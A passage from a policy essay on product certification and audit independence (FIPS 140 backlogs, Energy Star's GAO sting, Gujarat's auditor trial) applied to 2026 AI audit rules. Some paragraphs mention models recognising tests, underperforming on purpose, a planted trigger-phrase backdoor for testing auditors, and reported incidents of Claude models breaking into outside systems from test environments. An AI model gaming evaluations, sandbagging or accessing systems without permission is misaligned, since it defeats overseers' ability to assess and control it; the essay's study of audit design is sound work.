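| Go, version 1.26.0 | April 2026 | About 80 days | Still under discussion in mid-November 2026 |

In June 2024, NIST had already tried to shorten the queue by introducing interim certificates for modules submitted before that year. Laboratories tested these modules in full, but government reviewers checked only that the reports were complete. The certificates last two years instead of five, and a maker can extend one by submitting another report for full review. In *Final call to submit for interim validation*, the testing company atsec acknowledged that the lighter review gave "reduced assurance". NIST says the measure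 greatly increased the number of submissions it could process, while Lawlor says it didn't shorten waiting times much. Both could be right if NIST used interim certificates to clear old cases while new ones kept arriving.

In October 2025 the programme told laboratories that it would review some modules, such as Level 1 software, less extensively. It aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of the year and eliminate it by mid-2026. It missed the second target, but the wait has become much shorter, possibly in part because reviews are less thorough. On 30 November 2026, NIST's list had 181 modules and named 172 of them. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for a review to start, and nine of those had reached that stage within the previous five weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025, though an unpaid fee can also hold up a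 module. Most of the other named modules were under review or waiting for someone to answer comments.

NIST is also trying to automate the submission of full reports. Celi, Calis and colleagues write in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviewers have "struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules and with faster software releases. Under the new system, a server lists the evidence a module needs, and the laboratory uploads it in a standard format. But Barry Fussell, who worked on both this system and ACVP, says in atsec's *Now is the Time* that the new system was never meant to give instant results as ACVP does. A person still has to judge whether the documents are convincing, because a program can check only that they are there.

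Certification delays affect which software people use. When version 1.0.0 of the Go module got its certificate in April 2026, version 1.26.0 was already available but only just entering the queue. The newer version had safety improvements and a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. As with patched Common Criteria products, customers who needed a certificate had to stay with the older version. NIST has sometimes encouraged this, as in 2020, when it cited a "significant backlog" and recommended modules that were already certified.

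The problem became more urgent on 21 September 2026, the last day on which agencies could choose modules certified under the old FIPS 140-2 standard for new systems. Agencies can keep using these modules in existing systems, and NIST tells them to do so until replacements are ready. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, lets providers keep the old module or switch early if the replacement is still awaiting certification, but they must record either choice as a risk. This seems more sensible than treating every uncertified module as equivalent to no encryption, because the newer module may well be safer.

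## Who chooses and pays the tester

Product makers hire their own laboratories under both FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria, and critics say this rewards lenient testers. Most of their evidence is anecdotal, but two studies tested certifiers and auditors directly. In one, US government investigators applied for a product label on behalf of companies that didn't exist. In the other, economists changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at more than 200 Indian factories.

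### A petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than ordinary ones. In 2010, makers of most kinds of products could get the label by filling in a form with their own efficiency figures. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented 20 products and four companies, which they gave websites and rented mailboxes. All four companies became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Fifteen products got the label, officials rejected two, and three had received no answer when the investigation ended.

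One of the 15 was an 18-inch-high alarm clock that ran on petrol. Officials admitted that probably nobody had read its description, because the efficiency figures had passed an automated plausibility check. The programme also approved an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials questioned the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on their list, but accepted an email in which the fictitious maker confirmed the figure.

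Four of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body. Officials rejected a fan after the body named in its application said it had never tested the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked results from an accredited laboratory. They approved an air cleaner without contacting the safety laboratory named in its application, and they never answered the fourth application. Of the 16 products that needed no outside verification, officials gave 14 the label and rejected none. Outside verification therefore worked when someone contacted the outside body.

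GAO made false claims deliberately, so its results show how easily a dishonest maker could get the label, not how many real makers lied. It also didn't test the checks on products already in shops. Those checks sometimes worked. After competitors complained, the Energy Department had ordered LG to remove the label from some refrigerators, though customers had already bought them.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun planning stricter checks before GAO published its findings. According to ENERGY STAR slides, since January 2011 new products have had to be tested in a recognised laboratory and approved by a recognised certification body. ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification* confirms that this rule covers all labelled products. According to a later ENERGY STAR page, certification bodies also had to retest at least 10% of certified basic models.

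The reform ended self-declaration but still let makers do some of the testing. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* explains that a maker could use its own unaccredited laboratory if staff from a certification body watched or supervised the tests. Makers also took their products to a certification body on a published list, so they remained the certifiers' clients.

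The AI industry could adopt one of these checks with little effort. If a developer writes that an outside group tested its model, the group should be free to confirm what it tested and when. Contracts are often confidential, and sometimes even the evaluator's name is secret, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Factories that couldn't choose their auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost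 about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors apparently saved money by skipping some of the readings.

The researchers and the state's pollution regulator put about half of 473 eligible plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
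- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors weren't expecting it. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

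The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that hadn't hired it, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at comparison plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that worked on the trial, reports a 28% reduction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

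The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. These plants risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### Which change made the difference?

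The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and the changes also depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought an auditor more work even with rechecks. Assigned auditors who were paid only 24,000 rupees couldn't have afforded to take all the samples. Without rechecks, auditors could have collected the higher fee and continued to invent figures.

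The evidence about the bonus is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines required random assignment and double-checking, and 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the study, adds that the regulator adopted a predetermined fee. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't influence the choice either. Factories still pay for each audit, but the fee is fixed, so they can't offer more for a favourable report. This suggests that removing the client's control over the choice of auditor and the price may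 matter more than having someone else pay. But the reform covered the whole state, so there was no obvious comparison group to show whether it worked as well as the trial.

### How far this applies to AI auditors

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that the same auditor reports differently when its next job depends on the client. AI evaluators can depend on a developer even if it pays them nothing, because they need access to its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this may lead them to soften their conclusions. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a standard written by a group of evaluation organisations, can't prevent the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations. Paying evaluators from a central pool wouldn't solve this problem unless the developer also had to give access to whichever evaluator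 it was assigned.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, with more capacity than the new system could use. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. Of two well-known evaluators, METR had perhaps 20 to 50 staff and Apollo Research perhaps 15 to 20. If only two organisations can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, choosing between them at random changes little.

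Confidentiality makes it harder to change auditors. A Gujarat auditor could do the job in three one-day visits with standard equipment. An AI auditor may need weeks to understand a developer's systems, and the developer has to trust it with trade secrets and security details. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. The auditor could then use what it had learned without having to please the client to keep the job.

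The recheck is the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. Engineers could measure the same factory outlet with the same kind of instrument to see whether the auditor's figure was roughly right. No instrument can show whether an AI model would deceive its users next month, and two competent teams could reach different conclusions. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with the second team might encourage them to run only standard tests and leave out unusual findings.

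A second auditor with the same access could still catch invented or careless work by repeating parts of an audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes. A regulator could also plant a known fault, for example by asking a developer to prepare a model that drops its safeguards when its input contains a certain phrase, and then see which auditors find it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea, a theoretical contract proposed by Rahman in 2012, in which the person in charge randomly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Planted faults would test auditors much as GAO's invented products tested Energy Star, though only on faults that somebody already knows how to create.

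Even accurate AI audits might not change what developers do. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants faced closure if an auditor reported their pollution honestly. A developer that can release its model regardless of the auditor's findings has much less reason to respond to them.

### Who else could pay?

Donors and AI developers now provide most of the money for outside assessments. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives, which could be combined.

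| Who would pay | Why it could help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may ignore harms that their policies don't cover |
| A pool run by a regulator | A developer can't reward a lenient auditor with a higher fee | Officials may favour certain auditors or developers |
| Business customers in high-stakes or regulated fields | They suffer when a model fails in their own work | Each may wait for the others to pay |
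| An industry-wide levy | Even a small levy could fund many more audits | The body that runs it may depend on its largest contributors |

The proposal gives particular attention to insurers and regulators, because they have more reason than a developer to want an accurate assessment. But an insurer has little reason to pay for an audit of risks it doesn't cover, and governments have yet to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from coverage. The proposal doesn't recommend any of these models, because there is little evidence of how well they work, but it calls for urgent research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Several of its contributors work for evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in how the market develops.

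*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that no single client provide a large share of an auditor's revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%. If a firm audited only the six companies in the White House agreement and earned equal amounts from them, each would provide about 17% of its revenue, which is above both limits. The firm would need other kinds of client, or the limit would have to be higher for AI.

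Funding evaluators through donations avoids direct payment by developers but raises other questions about independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with leading AI companies and take no payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman objects that under AEF-1, the Forum's standard, an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Readers should be able to find out about such ties, even though they don't show that an evaluation is wrong.

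A pooled fund could reduce donors' influence over evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one with independent managers and published criteria for who qualifies as an assessor. Independent management would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closer to the Gujarat system. It proposes a US federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would still pay for the audits but would no longer choose the auditors.

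In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticizes the White House agreement by asking who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the record of the Common Criteria suggests that the question is fair. Accreditation would help, but it wouldn't be enough alone. Gujarat's regulator had certified its auditors before the trial, and they still filed false reports. The clearinghouse would probably also need to recheck some of the AI auditors' work.

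The plan's weakest part is that joining is voluntary. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, and one that receives a harsh report might leave, which would restore some of its old influence. Even in Gujarat, where the audits were compulsory, about 30% of the plants in the trial filed no report in a given year. Governments could make membership more attractive by buying AI services only from participants. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and a clearinghouse that had to keep its members happy might do that.

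The body would also have to withstand political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so it wants private auditors to do the work under government oversight. But the government would still run the clearinghouse, so an official could assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company. A random draw among qualified auditors, like the one Gujarat's software makes, would be harder to manipulate than a case-by-case decision.

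### Cost, speed and expertise

Electronic Design's *Passing the stress test for energy efficiency* (2011) reports that a new Energy Star requirement made manufacturers worry about the price of outside testing. AI audits are much more expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the most thorough kinds several million dollars a year.

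A pool could spread that cost. Suppose six developers each paid $5 million a year. The pool could then fund 30 audits at $1 million each, and smaller developers could pay less. A low price can also be a warning sign, as in Gujarat, where factories were paying less than an honest audit cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform there cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. No one can yet calculate this for AI, because the harm that an audit prevents is much harder to measure.

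Developers can also object that an unfamiliar auditor would delay a release. Assessments now rarely last more than a few weeks, and some last only days. The clearinghouse could assign auditors a year or more in advance, so they would already understand the company's systems when a new model was ready. The clearinghouse should avoid reviewing every report itself, or it could create a queue like the one for FIPS 140 certificates.

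The shortage of experts is a more serious objection to assigning evaluators at random. In NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), commenters warned that too few people were qualified to evaluate AI systems. A developer may have a good reason to choose a particular evaluator, such as its knowledge of biological weapons, and a random draw could send a less capable one.

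Steady funding might attract more experts, but training them takes time. Meanwhile, the clearinghouse could pick at random among organisations qualified to lead an audit and let the one picked hire the specialists it needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks under the lead organisation, if the audit report discloses their financial interests. The same specialists might still work on many audits, but the developer wouldn't have chosen them.

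## AI audits and evaluations in the law and practice of 2026

The clearinghouse is still a proposal. For now, outside checks on the most capable AI models depend mainly on a voluntary agreement in the United States, state laws that have not yet produced a compulsory audit, and the European Union's AI Act. None of these includes a test suite that a model must pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives reasons why writing one is hard. Evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, nobody can easily predict how people will use or misuse a model, and there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

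### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
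- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with them.

The outside auditor therefore examines the company's controls and doesn't certify its models. The auditor could truthfully report that a company monitors its models well even if the monitoring shows that one of them is dangerous. The board committee would then have to make sure the company acted.

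The accord included no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met with the companies. Stan lists these dates.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
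| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards for technical controls are due, and they write those standards themselves. Under the Common Criteria, a maker can also write its own Security Target, but a government reviewer reads it before issuing a certificate. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so shared ones may follow, but the first auditors will probably start without them.

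Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, much as buyers of Windows 2000 saw "EAL4" without the assumptions behind it. If the evaluator had also helped design the controls, it would be reviewing its own work.

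None of the four layers protects against gaming. This matters more when an auditor relies on a test of the model's behaviour, which the model may recognise as a test, than when the auditor checks whether an alarm reaches the right people.

A company that breaks the accord faces no new legal penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms similarly. The task force has since taken a sterner tone, telling developers in October to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

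The companies already report some incidents. Before the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. The companies deserve credit for these reports, but when a company reports its own failures, outsiders can't tell from its reports how many it left out.

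Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force's chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Khronos and Bluetooth SIG show that companies can write common rules and enforce them against one another. But those consortia own trademarks that makers need to sell their products. An AI developer can sell its model without such a trademark, so the new body would need another way to punish members that break the rules.

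### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has started implementing the third layer. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, was getting access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture.

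Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the information to evaluators such as METR, who publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks. The public has to trust METR's judgement, just as buyers of Windows had to trust the laboratory's because they couldn't read the confidential part of its report. But METR has no agreed specification to compare the company with, so its conclusions depend more on its own reasoning than the laboratory's did.

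Eleven days before the accord, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on such arrangements. Besides the limits on evaluators' business ties and payments, it asks for the following:

- Evaluators have full control over what they write.
- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
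- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access. The company can remove sensitive details before publication, but only for good reasons and within a time limit.
- Evaluators can speak to the board directly, without the company filtering what they say.
- The company doesn't retaliate against unwelcome findings, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluators' funding would survive a dispute.
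- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' private data, and can talk to staff alone.

Anthropic's arrangement meets some of these conditions, at least on paper. Anthropic uses several evaluators, promises them deep access and says they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Large consulting companies may find it harder to meet the condition about other significant business, because AI developers are their potential clients, suppliers and partners.

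Inviting several organisations also helps because an evaluator who spends months among a developer's staff may start to share their assumptions, which independence rules don't prevent. The laboratories that repeatedly examined Infineon's chips had a similar problem, since each evaluation built on the last. A second team with different assumptions is more likely to notice what the first takes for granted.

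Developers sometimes use outsiders to provide expertise or staff they lack, rather than to check their conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this "supplementation". It can make a model safer, but if the developer controls the work, it is still a first-party assessment. A report that mentions "third-party testing" should therefore make clear whether the outsiders checked the developer's claims or helped it to test.

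### Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois became the first US state to require audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits become compulsory only a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had similar transparency laws, and DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit as the main difference.

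Under all three laws, a covered developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires an independent third party to audit the developer's compliance. The state decides which subjects the framework must cover, such as cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company, but the developer writes the details. A developer that promises little can therefore pass the audit more easily than one that promises a lot. Publication reduces this problem somewhat, because critics can compare companies' frameworks.

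The audit covers only developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). This spares small companies the expense. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded company could train a very capable model before it had many customers.

An auditor who checks compliance doesn't need to rely much on the model's answers, so a model that recognises when it is being tested is less able to distort the result. The auditor can ask whether the company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and what happened next. The risk is that the auditor accepts good paperwork without checking what the company did. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as setting rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, which should at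 least make a superficial audit easier to spot.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The most thorough audits could cost several million dollars a year, so the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to pay for one. Bad publicity, or a customer who asks to see the audit, may be a stronger incentive.

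California has started by regulating AI auditors, through two new laws described in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", a common name for AI auditors in state bills. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Neither law, as the coalition describes it, requires developers to hire an auditor. The coalition is a sympathetic source, since it advised lawmakers on these measures and wants more of them.

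A registry resembles accreditation only if somebody checks applicants' competence before listing them, and even that wasn't enough in Gujarat. California's registry would be more useful if the state could also remove auditors for poor work and occasionally did so.

Virginia's HB 797 goes less far, directing a legislative commission to study how the state might license AI auditors and to recommend a law. The coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

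The three states could complement one another, with Illinois creating demand for audits while California and Virginia decide who may perform them. They could also define an AI audit in three different ways. The coalition notes that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that NIST published in 2023. State lawmakers are using it as a starting point.

### The European Union's rules

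The EU's AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The act itself leaves the evaluation to the developer.

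Outside evaluators come in through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators will test their models for systemic risks as well, with two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the process.
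- The company looked for a qualified evaluator early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find one. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

The first exception resembles a derivative Wi-Fi certificate, because a new product inherits an old result. But a Wi-Fi derivative has to use identical Wi-Fi parts, while an AI developer has to argue that a different model is about as safe as the old one, which requires far more judgement. The second exception seems reasonable while evaluators are scarce, though it gives companies little reason to help the market for evaluations grow.

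The code deals with gaming more directly than the American arrangements do. Signatories must use testing methods that make testers less likely to underestimate a model's abilities, including when the model performs badly on purpose. This requirement helps only to the extent that such methods exist. Signatories must also send the Commission a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

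The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

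These powers are stronger than those of most of the product schemes, but the EU doesn't issue a certificate. A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, and the Commission may examine it later. In this respect the system is closer to Bluetooth's declarations and audits than to the Common Criteria.

It is uncertain whether the Commission will use its powers against large American companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the analyst Anton Leicht's sceptical view that the EU has repeatedly delayed its rules and that enforcement is politically fragile. The paper also reports a disagreement about whether the rules affect models used outside the EU. A company can cheaply give European customers more paperwork while selling everyone the same model, but the code's safety measures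 apply to the model itself, and a company is unlikely to build a less safe version just for other markets.

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding rule requiring developers to have their models evaluated. Several of these governments have set up bodies that study AI models, but almost none can act on what they find.

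The same study found that the rules contain no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. An earlier comparison of the California and EU rules had found the same gaps. A certification body that heard only about disasters would have trouble noticing a flaw like the one in Infineon's key generation, which had caused no known identity theft in Estonia when researchers discovered it.

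### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an AI audit need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Like the Common Criteria levels, they grade how deep the examination went, not how safe the thing examined is.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Status |
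|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular AI system | Much of what the company tells them | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
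| AAL-4 | The same, closely enough to rule out serious deception by the company | As little as possible | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that it tested whether its final model would help people with biological weapons and fixed the problems it found. An auditor at the lowest level might test the model and read the company's report, trusting that customers get the same model. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the staff who approved the release and read the records of their decision. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had prepared a special version for the audit, altered its records or kept another model on undisclosed computers.

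Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons, and they want governments, donors and companies to pay for research and trials. The biological weapons example suggests that auditors still need a reliable way to confirm which model is running on which computers. They also need access to nearly everything the company does, which the company would have to give without exposing its secrets to thieves. Copies of most leading AI models are not for sale, so an auditor cannot check them the way a government laboratory can check a smart card, by buying one in a shop and comparing it with the one it tested.

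The proposal also covers more than most certificates do. It includes deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as user addiction. Auditors would examine the company as a whole, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release. The accord and the Illinois act also cover company practices, so they are closer to this approach than to the certification of single products.

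An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when any of them stopped being true. Automatic monitoring would track the parts that change quickly, and a new release or a serious accident would trigger a fresh review.

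### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

An accurate evaluation is of little use if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tried to measure how often this happens. It collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about advanced models.

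Most of those findings weren't clear warnings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a model change, and attributed it to the finding. They found none for 154, or 86%.

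This figure shows how little the public can verify, but it isn't an estimate of how often companies do nothing. Suppose an evaluator publishes a way around a model's safeguards in June, and in August the developer fixes the problem in a new version but doesn't mention the evaluator. The study would count that as no documented response. If developers had addressed half of the 154 findings without saying so, the true rate of response would be 57% instead of 14%. The study also excludes evaluations that companies commissioned and kept confidential, some of which probably led to fixes before release.

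Attribution can also mislead in the other direction, since a company might credit an outside report for a change it had already planned. What counts as "proportionate" is a judgement on which the researchers and a developer could honestly disagree.

Quiet fixes are less of a problem for the study's findings about governments, since new laws and regulations are normally public. The researchers documented some policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. The study compares this with the oversight of food, medicines, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for response and follow-up would help. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* and signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so he already favoured stronger outside checks.

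GAO had a similar difficulty with the Common Criteria, because confidentiality agreements made it hard to count the fixes. An AI scheme could avoid this by requiring developers to respond to each significant finding within a set time, even if only to disagree. EUCC already gives makers of certified products up to 30 days to propose a remedy for some breaches.

### Who should do the checking?

Desai proposes addressing the gaps in the accord by building on the assurance profession. She wants minimum qualifications, defined criteria, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent reviews of the assessors' quality. She also wants customers to be told which safeguards the assessor examined and which it left out. She accepts that checks must be affordable for smaller developers and that traditional auditors can't judge a model's behaviour without technical specialists.

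She praises a new offering that comes close to ordinary certification. AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, which works on insurance for AI, have combined two existing products. One is SOC 2, a report in which an accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. The other is AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Assessors repeat AIUC-1's technical tests every three months, much more often than most certified products are reviewed, but a developer can release several versions in that time. A certificate for an agent that handles customer complaints would also be little evidence of whether the model behind it could help someone plan a cyberattack.

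*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments had a similar power over laboratories under the Common Criteria, but critics say they never used it, so the new body would need to show early that it was willing to use its own.

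The Center for Democracy and Technology is more cautious, arguing that outside assessment will work only if policymakers get eight factors right. It warns that a bad scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. Its staff cite a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. An audit requirement can therefore produce audits for years without protecting many job applicants.

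Others would rather have the government do the testing, or keep outside checks voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers can choose whether to take part. Government testers don't depend on the developer for fees, and they may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a private evaluator can't. But if taking part is voluntary, they can test a model only when its developer gives them access.

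Outsiders also know little about how the government's review works. In September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish the framework behind it. Without that framework, outsiders cannot interpret a company's claim that its model went through federal review. The Common Criteria at least publishes the requirements each product had to meet.

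Congress has considered going further. A discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated June, has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, and a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body.

Any of these assessors would have to work quickly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The June order gives federal testers a month at most. This avoids the long delays of the Orange Book, but a month may be too short to find a difficult flaw, since Roche needed about two years to find EUCLEAK.

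## Which certification features fit AI models

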